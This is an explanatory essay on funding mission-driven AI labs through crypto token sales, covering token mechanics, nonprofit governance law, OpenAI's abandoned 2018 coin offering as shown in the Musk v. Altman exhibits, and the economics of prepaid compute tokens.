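# Token sales and crypto funding for mission-driven AI labs: the arguments, the evidence and the governance risks

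## Token sales, nonprofit boards and the cost of AI research

A mission-driven AI lab is an AI developer with a legal duty, or at least a public pledge, to serve a purpose other than profit. A nonprofit often owns or controls it. Such a lab usually needs more money than donors will give, but investors who could supply the rest want a return and some say in how it is run. Two proposed ways around this problem are selling a crypto token to the public and accepting money that other people have made in crypto. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, considered a token sale in January 2018 and dropped the plan within weeks. The episode became evidence years later in Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

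### How a token sale works

A blockchain is an electronic ledger that a network of computers keeps without a central bookkeeper. A token is a transferable unit on such a ledger. The issuer decides what comes with it, such as access to a service, a vote on the project's decisions or a stream of payments. Some tokens come with nothing, and their holders can only hope to resell them at a higher price. The obvious token for an AI lab to sell is a prepaid compute token, which the holder could later exchange for computing time or AI services from the lab.

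An initial coin offering (ICO), or token sale, is the first public sale of a project's own token. According to the *Investor Bulletin* published by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2017, a promoter usually sells tokens for dollars or virtual currencies and tells buyers that the money will fund a platform, which the tokens may later let them use. *Initial Coin Offerings* (2019), from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, explains that token buyers typically don't own part of the company, as shareholders do, or lend to it, as bondholders do. Apart from any obligations under securities law, the issuer owes them only what the token's terms promise.

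A sale normally begins with a white paper, which sets out those terms, what the project means to build, what the token will do and how the team will spend the proceeds. Buyers often have little else to go on, since the product may not exist yet. The SEC's staff urged them to find out whether they could return a token for a refund and whether anything limited resale.

The project next decides how to allocate the tokens among founders, staff, early investors, its own reserve and the public, and whether to put a ceiling on the supply. *Designing a Token Economy* (Kivilo, Norta and colleagues, 2026) defines the supply as last period's tokens plus any new ones, minus any that the project has destroyed, up to the ceiling if there is one. A ceiling encourages people to hoard the token instead of using it, but without one, holders have to trust the issuer not to dilute them.

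Two published examples show how tokens might be divided, though neither should be taken as typical. *Kladia Liquidity Deflator (KLD)* (2026), the plan for one small token, allocates 25% of a fixed supply of 10 billion to the co-founders, team and advisers, 10% to a company reserve, and 5% to community uses and giveaways. Another 55% goes into an escrow that releases tokens monthly, and smaller funds share the remaining 5%. *EconAgentic in DePIN Markets* (2025) models networks whose members supply hardware and receive tokens as pay. In its model, the team and venture investors get 20% each, and the hardware providers get 60%. Where tokens carry votes, the allocation also determines who can outvote whom.

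A careful plan holds back the insiders' share, because founders who could sell everything on the first day would have little reason to finish the work. Vesting hands over the tokens in stages, usually after a "cliff", an initial period in which the holder receives nothing. A lock-up bars people from selling tokens they already have. *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (2025) uses a formula in which the cliff counts towards the vesting period and, once it ends, the holder is entitled to tokens in proportion to the time passed. With a four-year schedule and a one-year cliff, a founder would receive a quarter of the total on a single day. The KLD plan also runs for four years with a one-year cliff, but its count starts when the cliff ends, so the team gets one thirty-sixth of its share, about 69 million tokens, each month for the remaining three years. Other holders have good reason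 to prefer the KLD schedule, because large unlocking events can make a token's price more volatile, as Kivilo and colleagues note.

A project can sell tokens before or after its product exists. An early sale appeals to a lab because it pays for development, but buyers get only the promise of a product, and Kivilo and colleagues warn of concentrated holdings and opportunistic selling where vesting is weak. A project may first sell privately to a few investors, often at a discount, and then open the sale to the public. Private rounds raise money quickly, but they concentrate ownership and annoy the people who pay more later. A project may also give tokens away in an "airdrop" to attract users.

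After the sale, the project seeks a listing on one or more crypto exchanges, where holders can trade the token. Some exchanges also run the first sale for a fee. A listing lets buyers sell their tokens and gives the token a public price. The project raises new money from a listing only when it sells tokens from its own reserve. The SEC's staff cautioned that these exchanges may not be registered, in which case their customers may lack the protections that come with a stock listing.

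The reserve is part of the treasury, the cash, crypto and own tokens that a project holds to pay its costs. Suppose a lab creates a billion tokens, sells 100 million of them at $1, keeps 400 million and allots the rest to staff and early backers. It now has $100 million from the sale and a reserve worth $400 million on paper. If the price falls to 20 cents, the reserve is worth only $80 million, and selling tokens to pay salaries may lower the price further. If the lab took payment in another cryptocurrency and never converted it to dollars, the $100 million could also lose value.

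Some projects commit to spending rules. Ratio1, a blockchain project for AI computing, keeps its treasury in separate wallets for research, marketing, grants and other purposes, according to the project's own account in *Ratio1* (2025). Payments need several signatures, depend on milestones and appear on a public ledger. The project's foundation has promised not to sell or distribute tokens from three of the pools for at least twelve months. These precautions are sensible, but the founding company holds all the wallets, so the signatures protect buyers only as far as the signatories are independent of that company.

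### Four ways crypto money reaches a lab

A lab can draw on crypto wealth in four ways, of which issuing a token is the most complicated. People who argue about "crypto funding" do not always make clear which one they mean.

| Route | Who pays | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gift in crypto | Anyone who holds cryptocurrency | No stake and no repayment, only the charity's duty to use the gift for its purpose |
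| Grant from a crypto fortune | A person or fund that grew rich in crypto, perhaps paying in dollars | The same, plus any conditions in the grant agreement |
| Equity | A crypto firm or its investment arm | Shares, with a part of any gain in the company's value and sometimes votes |
| The lab's own token | The public, private buyers or both | Whatever the token's terms grant, and the chance to resell |

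A lab that receives a gift in crypto can sell it the same day and have little further exposure to crypto markets. A lab funded by a grant or an equity purchase is exposed to the payer. If the payer's fortune collapses, a bankruptcy estate may try to recover some of the money. Equity funding also requires an entity that can issue shares, which a nonprofit cannot do. Only a token sale makes the lab the issuer of a traded token, with a market price to worry about and many holders with views on how it should spend its time.

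### Who answers for a nonprofit

A US nonprofit has no owners. In California, where much of the AI industry works, a charitable corporation may not distribute profits, gains or dividends to any person, according to the state Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. Its founders may dissolve it, but they cannot take back its assets, which must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. The ban on distributing profits would presumably also apply to a token that gave its holders a share of the charity's surplus.

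(The vocabulary is a trap here. In California a "public benefit corporation" is a charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, it is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission alongside its shareholders' returns. From here on, PBC means the Delaware kind.)

A board of directors runs the nonprofit, and each director owes it two duties. The duty of care requires the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in the same position, including reasonable inquiries before a decision. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in the organization's best interest and not to profit personally from its activities. Attorney General guidance in Maine and guidance in other states describe these duties in much the same terms. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Guide for Charity Board Members* adds that directors must help the organization obtain adequate resources and protect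 the assets it already has. These two obligations conflict when someone proposes a token sale. A board would neglect the first if it refused even to look at a large new source of money, and the second if it staked the charity's name and reserves on a volatile asset without much study.

Drafting the token allocation raises the issue of directors' loyalty to the charity. If a nonprofit lab set aside tokens for founders on its board, California's self-dealing rules would very likely apply. The board would have to find that the deal was fair and reasonable, and that the charity could not have got better terms with reasonable effort. A majority of the directors, not counting those who stood to gain, would then have to approve it.

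A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue directors who fail in their duties, so that job belongs mainly to the state attorney general, though fellow directors and a few others can also go to court. In California the attorney general can audit a charity, sue to recover lost assets and ask a judge to remove directors. The office's auditors look specifically for losses from speculative investments and failure to diversify, so a charity with most of its reserves in its own token would invite that scrutiny. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

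### A charity that owns a company

The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Can a Nonprofit Own a For-Profit?* explains that a nonprofit can nevertheless own every share of a for-profit company. A company cannot own a nonprofit, although it can sometimes choose all of the nonprofit's directors and so largely control it. Mooney's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* cites two precedents for a nonprofit owning a company, the Mozilla Foundation, whose linked corporation develops the Firefox browser, and the charities associated with TED Conferences. This structure appeals to mission-driven labs because the company can sell shares and pay staff in them while the charity's board stays in charge.

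OpenAI is an example of a nonprofit controlling a company without owning most of it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Under the October 2025 structure described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the company's equity at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Yet the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It has this power through a special class of shares, and the agreement between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) guarantees its control for as long as it holds them. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that on safety and security questions the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

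Whether such control works depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025), by two academics at Berkeley and Copenhagen, argues that lawmakers have worried too much about a nonprofit's independence from its donors and founders, and too little about its independence from investors in the subsidiary. The same test would apply to holders of a voting token issued by the subsidiary, since they would also have a financial interest in the company and some power over its decisions. At closing, all but one of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not serve on the company's board.

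### Why donations fall short

Computing and staff account for most of what an AI lab spends. To train a large model, a lab runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, after paying for many smaller experiments to work out what to train. It pays again whenever someone uses the finished model. The next model generally needs more computing than the last, so costs keep growing, while a donor's gift is usually a fixed sum. A nonprofit can charge for services and borrow, but lenders look for revenue or collateral, and a young research lab tends to have neither. Hiring is also harder because rival companies can offer researchers shares that may multiply in value.

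OpenAI has given similar reasons for changing its own structure. While regulators were still reviewing the most recent change, OpenAI said it would let the company raise the capital its mission required. OpenAI's investors and staff stood to gain from the plan, so its statement is not neutral evidence. Still, any lab that wanted to train the largest models on donations alone would face the same need for capital.

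Donors want the mission carried out. They get no financial return, and their main leverage is that they can withhold the next gift. Equity investors want their shares to gain value, and large ones usually want votes or board seats to protect the investment. A lab can limit investors' gains with capped-return equity, which pays out no more than a fixed multiple of the investment and leaves any surplus to the nonprofit. OpenAI's earlier subsidiary worked this way. Aprill and Loui, writing with Jill Horwitz, observed that protecting OpenAI's charitable purposes would still depend on how the board members exercised their fiduciary duties.

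Token buyers are harder to describe because they want different things. Some intend to use the service, while others intend to sell the token at a profit and may not care what the lab does as long as the price rises. Kivilo and colleagues cite research in which speculators crowd out users when prices swing widely, and a prepaid compute token would put the two groups at odds. If its price tripled, traders who held it would profit, but a university team that had budgeted in dollars and not yet bought its tokens could afford only a third of the computing it had planned, unless the lab changed how much computing each token bought.

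## OpenAI's plan for a coin offering in January 2018

OpenAI's founders considered selling a coin because they expected to need far more computing than donors would pay for. On July 12, 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He believed it could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI (2024) published his email in a December post about its dispute with Musk.

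Sutskever's request for the following year was far smaller than $10 billion. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training a model, to 5,000, which he estimated would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them. At that price, $10 billion would have bought more than three million GPUs. OpenAI reported about $33 million in revenue for 2017, mostly donations and grants, according to Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of trial exhibits. At that rate, raising $10 billion would take about 300 years.

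### Looking for $10 billion

The founders first tried to set up a for-profit company that could sell shares. Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair and largest donor, favored the idea, and his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation on September 15, 2017. The talks failed over control. On September 13, Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence on the board to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. A draft share table from that month gave him 51.2% of the equity, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each.

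On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that this structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He wrote that the others could either leave and start something of their own or carry on with the nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to stay. The exhibits in Techyes show that he had already told Birchall in August to withhold his usual quarterly gift of $5 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime, according to a March post by OpenAI (2024).

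Donations were the remaining option. Two days after the quarrel, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who relayed messages between Musk and OpenAI, reported that the founders disagreed about how much they could raise. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also told her that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, disliked the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to anything. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Open Philanthropy had already granted OpenAI $30 million that year. Even if Brockman and Sutskever were right, donations would cover only a few percent of the $10 billion.

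In private notes dated November 6, 2017, Brockman recorded how the founders ranked their options. Their first choice was a "b-corp", their shorthand for a PBC, with suitable controls. Next came a well-funded nonprofit, and last came quitting to do something of their own. Musk's lawyers later quoted short extracts from the notes in court, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces longer ones. Each side chose the passages that suited it.

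In his notes, the clearest record of OpenAI's finances before the coin plan, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't yet make the work go faster. The founders wanted $10 billion, about 67 times that amount, to secure the hardware that Sutskever expected to need later.

According to Brockman's notes, Musk also told him that he had worked hard to win over Bill Gates without success, and that he hadn't expected to supply 70% of the cash contributions. Musk predicted that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". He still encouraged Brockman and Sutskever to try, and said he would learn from them if they succeeded.

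Musk's 70% looks about right for the period. In August 2017 Birchall counted $15.4 million in gifts from Musk for 2016 and $16 million so far for 2017, which together equal 68% of the revenue that OpenAI reported for the two years. The comparison is rough, since the 2016 gifts exceed OpenAI's entire revenue for that year, probably because some of the money passed through another nonprofit. Musk's share was much smaller over the longer run. OpenAI says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

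### Three weeks in January

Relations had improved by the new year. On January 1, 2018, Sutskever and Brockman each sent Musk a grateful message, and Sutskever called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world".

OpenAI says that about two weeks later, in mid-January, Musk congratulated the founders on a successful fundraise, agreed that they should hold a coin offering to raise $10 billion, and told them that they had solved the long-term funding problem. The offering would have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

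All of this comes from one party to a lawsuit, writing eight years after the event. OpenAI printed notes from September and November 2017 in the same post, but nothing from mid-January. Its March 2024 post about Musk doesn't mention a coin offering. Its December 2024 post reproduces Musk's email refusing one, but leaves the plan out of its timeline. Techyes's list of the trial exhibits released on April 29 and 30, 2026 doesn't include the agreement either. The only exhibits it lists from January 2018 are the two New Year messages and Musk's refusal. Musk could still have agreed on the phone, but OpenAI had good reason to publish a note of the conversation if it had one.

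Some press reports overstated the evidence for the claim. Cryptonewz (2026) and TokenPost's *Elon Musk Once Backed an OpenAI ICO Plan During Early Crypto Boom* both reported that published "call transcripts" showed Musk agreeing to the offering. OpenAI's post contains no such transcript. The call notes it reproduces are from September 2017, four months earlier, and concern the proposed for-profit company.

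Two emails from the time show that Musk at least knew about the plan. On January 21, Altman wrote to him, copying Brockman, Sutskever and Zilis, that he had spoken to some of OpenAI's safety team and that they had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future". Altman planned to ask the whole staff for their views the next day and to stress that they must keep the matter confidential. Musk replied within an hour with one word, "Absolutely".

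Altman wrote "the ICO" without explaining it, so Musk must have heard of it before. Musk also raised no objection, which fits OpenAI's account. However, he was most likely agreeing that Altman should consult the staff, which he could do while still undecided about the offering. The exchange makes the mid-January agreement more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The $10 billion target is also plausible but unconfirmed. Neither email gives a size for the offering, but the sum matches Sutskever's hardware estimate and the figure in Brockman's notes.

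Altman's sentence is also the only published record from that month of what the safety team thought. He didn't write who had objected, how many had or which effects they feared. The emails don't show whether the staff meeting took place or whether anyone changed their mind. Altman wrote that it was important to get "buy-in" and to let people weigh in early. He seems to have still hoped to go ahead at that point, and to have been asking staff about a plan that the leaders had already partly developed.

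Ten days later Musk turned the plan down. He seems to have been reacting to an unrelated message from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. Karpathy had sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the strongest universities. Within 45 minutes, Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

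He then addressed the offering in four sentences. He had considered it and would not support it. He thought that it would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO", that anything that seems too good to be true is, and that the idea had been "an unwise diversion". He did not argue that the sale would be illegal, betray OpenAI's charitable purpose or make AI less safe. The wording leaves his earlier position unclear, since he could have written "I have considered the ICO approach" whether he had agreed to it two weeks before or had never agreed at all.

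Most of the email was about other things. Musk called the board "very weak" and wanted far more donations and more credible directors. He warned that unless things improved, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly. He named only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla. Early the next morning he forwarded a message in which Karpathy proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it exactly right. So when Musk rejected the coin offering, he was also promoting a plan that would have made OpenAI depend on a company he ran. His worry about credibility may have been sincere, but he had a reason to want the alternatives to fail.

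Brockman answered that night. He wrote that he respected Musk's decision, which "matches the evolution of our own thinking", and that Altman had been working on a structure that didn't need a public offering. OpenAI now says that the founders had "soured on" the ICO by then. Their doubts were probably real, though Brockman had an obvious motive to be polite to a major donor who had just threatened to walk away. Altman had reported the safety team's worries ten days before, and he could hardly have begun designing a replacement in the nine hours between Musk's email and Brockman's reply.

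Musk's lawyers gave a different account in an amended complaint in November 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman proposed the ICO to relieve the nonprofit's financial struggles and that Musk stepped in to stop it. CryptoSlate's *Court filings reveal Elon Musk blocked OpenAI’s ICO plans* presented this as fact in its headline. The claim has some support, since Brockman called the refusal "your decision", which suggests that the founders treated Musk's opposition as final. But Brockman's notes from November, with their $150 million ceiling, don't suggest that OpenAI needed $10 billion to relieve a cash shortage. News coverage has tended to follow whichever side published last, reporting in 2024 that Musk blocked the coin and in 2026 that he backed it. The emails show Musk refusing and the founders already wavering, and either might have been enough to end the plan.

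### What the buyers would have received

The best description of the coin comes from a note written after OpenAI had dropped the plan. On March 25, 2018, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI was "no longer doing the ICO / 'instrument to purchase compute in advance' type structure". The inner quotation marks are hers and suggest that she was repeating someone else's phrase. If so, OpenAI meant to sell something close to a prepaid compute token. Brockman's reference to a "public offering" suggests that anyone could have bought it.

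The published emails contain no white paper, price, number of tokens or date on which holders could redeem them, and nothing about resale, votes or a share for the founders. OpenAI, which had no for-profit subsidiary at the time, says only that one would have been involved, so any more detailed account of the coin is a guess.

The most important missing term would have been the unit in which OpenAI promised the computing. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that hardware for AI would become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he was right and a token entitled its holder to 1,000 hours on a 2018 chip, OpenAI could have done the same work in 100 hours on a new chip a year later, and in 10 hours the year after that. Its debt to token holders would have shrunk almost to nothing, and the buyers would have paid a great deal for very little. If the token had instead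 entitled its holder to $1,000 of computing at the price on the day it was used, the debt would have kept its full value.

OpenAI would also have needed machines to serve the token holders. In 2018 it relied largely on other companies for computing. Altman had negotiated a large block of computing from Microsoft in 2016, and in December 2018 he was arranging to move OpenAI's work from Google to Microsoft. In his reply to Musk, Brockman listed a "massive AI data center" among three things that OpenAI still had to build over the next three years. Token buyers would have been paying for a data center that didn't exist, and OpenAI's researchers would have wanted the same machines. If the $10 billion had all gone to hardware for AGI, as Sutskever's estimate implied, OpenAI could have served the token holders only by slowing its research or by waiting for computing to become much cheaper.

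### From a coin to capped returns

Musk left OpenAI soon after his refusal and said goodbye to the staff on February 20. Zilis wrote in her March note that, instead of the coin, Altman was working on an investment for four or five large corporations. Their return would be capped at 50 times the money they put in, and they would receive it only if OpenAI built something like an AGI that made money. Zilis added that the corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

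That remark suggests that OpenAI would still offer access in return for funding. Coin buyers would have received a claim on its computing, and the corporations also wanted access, presumably to its technology. OpenAI would now be dealing with a handful of companies that could negotiate terms, instead of an unknown number of coin buyers who could resell to others. It also no longer had to promise anyone a quantity of computing.

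Altman told Zilis again in April that OpenAI was definitely not doing an ICO. Instead, it would sell capped-return equity through an unusual subsidiary, and he hoped to begin the first round within four to six weeks. Zilis expected most of the money in that round to come from Hoffman. Altman did not send Musk a term sheet until August 31, and the new partnership, OpenAI L.P., was formed in Delaware on September 19, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk.

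The term sheet opened with a warning that investors could lose everything and would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The partnership had no obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's directors owed duties only to the nonprofit. Altman told Musk that he would probably take no equity. Birchall, who saw the document the same day, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought that investors would care about their returns whatever the wording, according to the exhibits in Techyes.

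OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019. By then the cap for first-round investors was 100 times their money, double the figure in Zilis's note, although OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk named two investors, Hoffman and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and none of the large corporations.

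OpenAI had still not raised anything near $10 billion. In December 2018 Altman had told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years. Musk replied later that month that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". But when Altman sent Musk the draft announcement, Altman mentioned that OpenAI was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment, and by April he was asking Musk to discuss one from Microsoft.

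The equity route had its own problem, dependence on one very large investor. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The next month, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI could not compete with Google's AI lab DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

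## The case for financing a lab by selling tokens

SingularityNET announced a token sale in November 2017, about two months before OpenAI's founders gave up the idea of issuing a coin. The money would pay for an online marketplace where AI programs could sell services to people and to each other. Buyers would use the tokens to pay for AI services and to vote. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, objected to "a few companies essentially owning AI" and expected human-level AI to come from those companies if nothing changed, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017).

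### Who sold a token and who only planned to

Several newer projects share Goertzel's complaint. Sentient, which Princeton engineering professor Pramod Viswanath co-founded, calls closed-source AGI the most urgent risk of our time. Prime Intellect (2024), which began by pooling computing from many suppliers, opened with a pledge that power over AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Gensyn, whose network runs AI models in a way outsiders can check, wants to be "more of a public utility, than a private entity", according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*.

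SingularityNET and Gensyn have both sold tokens to the public. SingularityNET's sale sold out in a minute (Unlock Blockchain), and buyers received half of its one billion tokens (Invest In Blockchain). Gensyn put 3% of its supply on sale in December 2025 (Gensyn, 2025). Sentient planned to sell 2% of its supply when its token launched, according to *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a profile by the Korean crypto exchange Coinone. The crypto wallet service Zerion now lists the token (*Sentient (SENT)*).

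Bittensor, a network that pays people for supplying AI models, seems to have held no token sale. Bittensor described its January 2021 start, in slides that the Oklahoma Senate (2023) published, as a "fair launch", the crypto term for a launch with no advance sale to insiders. Fortune (2024) reported that until April 2024 people could get its token, TAO, only by "mining" it (earning it for work on the network), buying it on mid-sized exchanges or trading for it privately. Bittensor is therefore a precedent for paying contributors in tokens, but not for raising a lab's budget by selling them.

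Nous Research and Prime Intellect planned for tokens and then raised their largest sums from conventional investors. Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who adapted open models such as Meta's Llama. Schwartz (2025) reports in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* that in April 2025 Nous was still deciding whether to issue its own token or reward contributors in the currency of Solana, an existing blockchain. The investment firm Paradigm nevertheless invested on terms that valued the unissued token at $1 billion. Under30CEO's *Open Source AI Agent Maker Nous Research Targets Business Users* reports that in October 2026 Nous closed a $90 million round that valued the company instead of a token. Prime Intellect promised a system for "collective ownership of AI models", and the blogger defi-kai describes a token on a test network that would give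 holders votes and a claim on the models. But Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* reports that the company's July 2026 round was an equity financing.

### When donations run out

Sentient's founders attribute the weakness of open-source AI to a lack of funding. According to Coinone's profile, closed labs monopolize funding because they can offer investors high returns and have a clear way to charge customers. Viswanath told The Daily Princetonian (2025) that "in AI, you need more leverage to do real things". He got that leverage from an $85 million seed round, which grew out of an email to colleagues and students.

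A mission-driven lab can make a similar argument:

1. The lab needs far more computing than donors will pay for.
2. It cannot promise investors the profits that closed labs promise, because its mission may require it to give work away or hold a product back.
3. Some people will pay for a token who would neither donate nor buy shares on those terms.

Conclusion: the lab should sell them a token.

OpenAI's founders had good evidence for the first premise in 2017, when their most hopeful estimate of donations was a few percent of the sum they wanted. The third premise is harder to defend because a lab needs enough of these buyers to make a difference, and crypto investors have much less to spend than AI investors. *How AI Is Reshaping The Structure Of Crypto Venture Deals* (Cohen and Farber, 2026) reports that the data and AI company Databricks raised $5 billion in one round in August 2026,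 more than three times the $1.58 billion in disclosed venture funding for all crypto projects that month. Venture funding is only a rough guide to what the public would pay for a token, but the gap is large.

Supporters can reply that a token sale only has to beat donations, since a lab with a restrictive mission could not have raised Databricks' $5 billion anyway. This reply depends on the claim about fundraising, which looks weaker now than when these projects started. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), Prime Intellect trains open models and still raised $130 million from investors including Nvidia and Intel, after reaching, by its own account, more than $100 million in annualized revenue. Nous plans to sell businesses a paid version of its free software.

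Both companies found something they could charge for, though. A lab that wanted to spend years on safety research, or to withhold its best model, might have no such product. This kind of lab has the strongest case for selling a token, but buyers also have the most reason to doubt it, because the lab would have less to offer them.

### Money without shareholders

Musk complained in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. A token sale might let a lab avoid depending on one large investor, because an issuer can write a token with no votes, board seats or claim on profits. If enough people buy it anyway, the lab raises money and its board keeps control. Nonprofits have another reason to consider tokens, since they cannot issue shares.

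Projects often have a foundation, usually a nonprofit, issue and sell the token, hold the proceeds and fund the work. The Sentient Foundation describes itself as a nonprofit on its website, according to the podcast Block by Block. Gensyn's Cayman Islands foundation oversees a community treasury with 40.4% of the token supply and hires a separate development company for the technical work, according to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*. A mission-driven lab could copy this structure by having the foundation deal with token holders while the lab's own board kept choosing its research.

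People who buy a token expect something for their money. If the token pays them, it starts to resemble a share. If it gives them votes, they gain influence over the project. If it does neither, their only return is what they can resell it for.

Gensyn's token comes close to equity without being a share. Gensyn's main product is a set of markets where people bet on the answers to questions and an AI model decides who was right. Users pay fees in USDC, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. An automated program uses the fees to buy Gensyn's token, destroys 70% of what it buys, sends 29% to the treasury and gives 1% to whoever triggered the purchase. Each remaining token is then a slightly larger part of the supply, much as a share buyback benefits the shareholders who don't sell. The foundation also plans to gradually give holders a say over upgrades and treasury spending.

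Selling tokens did not free Gensyn from venture capital. The sale brought in about 15% of the $78 million or more that the project has raised, and most of the rest came from rounds led by the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sentient allots 12.45% of its tokens to investors. A lab that needed investors to get started would still have to answer to them after the sale.

Supporters have two decent replies. Votes on a network's rules and treasury are narrower than the right to elect a company's directors, so a lab can decide in advance which matters holders may vote on. Thousands of small holders would also find it much harder than Microsoft to bargain for an exclusive license. Both replies assume that the holders are small and scattered and that the lab can ignore its token's price. The cleaner solution is to sell something buyers want to use, with no right to votes or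 payments, and for an AI lab the obvious candidate is computing.

### Selling computing in advance

Universities, start-ups and other labs know they will need computing power in a few years, and some would pay for it now in return for a discount or a guaranteed place in the queue. A lab that needs money to build or rent machines could therefore raise it from its future customers.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lab sells 100 million tokens at $2 each, and each token entitles its holder to one hour on one GPU of a stated type. The lab raises $200 million and owes 100 million GPU-hours. Whether this is a good bargain for the lab depends on what an hour costs to supply when holders claim it, counting chips, power, buildings and staff.

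| Cost of supplying one GPU-hour | Cost of honoring every token | Result for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 million | $100 million left for research |
| $2 | $200 million | Nothing left |
| $3 | $300 million | $100 million short |

The sale is a debt payable in computing. If an hour of computing costs the lab $3, it receives $200 million and later provides services that cost it $300 million. If holders claimed their hours three years after the sale, that would be like borrowing at about 14% a year. If an hour costs $1, the lab pays back only half of what it received, which is very good terms for a loan. But it still has to keep $100 million in reserve. If it had already spent the whole $200 million on training a model, it would have to find that money elsewhere.

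Buyers, by contrast, lose if the market price of an hour also falls to $1, because a customer who paid $2 could have waited and bought twice as many hours. Fixing the token's value in dollars would protect that customer, as it would have protected OpenAI's buyers, but the lab would then owe the full $200 million.

Keeping the promise also takes up computing capacity. Suppose the lab runs 20,000 GPUs around the clock, which gives it about 175 million GPU-hours a year. Holders would use 57% of that if they all redeemed in the same year, or about 14% a year if they spread their claims evenly over four years. The lab could limit how many tokens it redeems each month, but a token is worth less to a customer with a deadline if they might have to wait.

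The market price of computing also limits what such a token should be worth. A customer has no reason to pay $10 for a token that buys an hour of computing if a cloud company sells the same hour for $3. The token's price could rise a long way only if computing became scarce or traders stopped caring what the token could buy. A lab that sold a prepaid compute token honestly would therefore have to tell speculators not to expect large gains, and it would probably raise less money as a result.

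The closest real example is a membership from DGrid, a network that gives users access to other companies' AI models. Members pay $1,580 for the first year and receive $300 in AI credits each month and rights to a share of DGrid's future tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *DGrid Brings AI and Crypto Communities Together as Genesis Revenue Tops $20M*, which reads like a press release. The credits total $3,600 a year, so DGrid sells a dollar of credit for about 44 cents. With more than 13,000 members, it could owe over $46 million of credits in a year against about $20 million of sales. The offer makes sense only if many credits go unused or DGrid can supply them for much less than face value. Some members may be paying mainly for the future tokens, which cost DGrid nothing to create.

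Critics will ask why any of this needs a blockchain. A lab could sell prepaid credits through an ordinary contract, and customers may prefer to pay in dollars. When Gensyn launched its sale, it listed payments first among the token's uses, but its later transparency filing lists three main roles, none of them payment.

The main advantage of a token over a contract is that holders can resell it. A university that lost its grant could sell its hours to someone else, so it would take less risk by paying early. CoinFund, an early investor in Prime Intellect, hoped the company's work would lead to "tokenized compute", which would make computing an interchangeable commodity. Traders could also carry the risk during the years before the lab had any machines, when few customers would want to pay. A lab could get part of this advantage without a token by letting customers transfer their credits.

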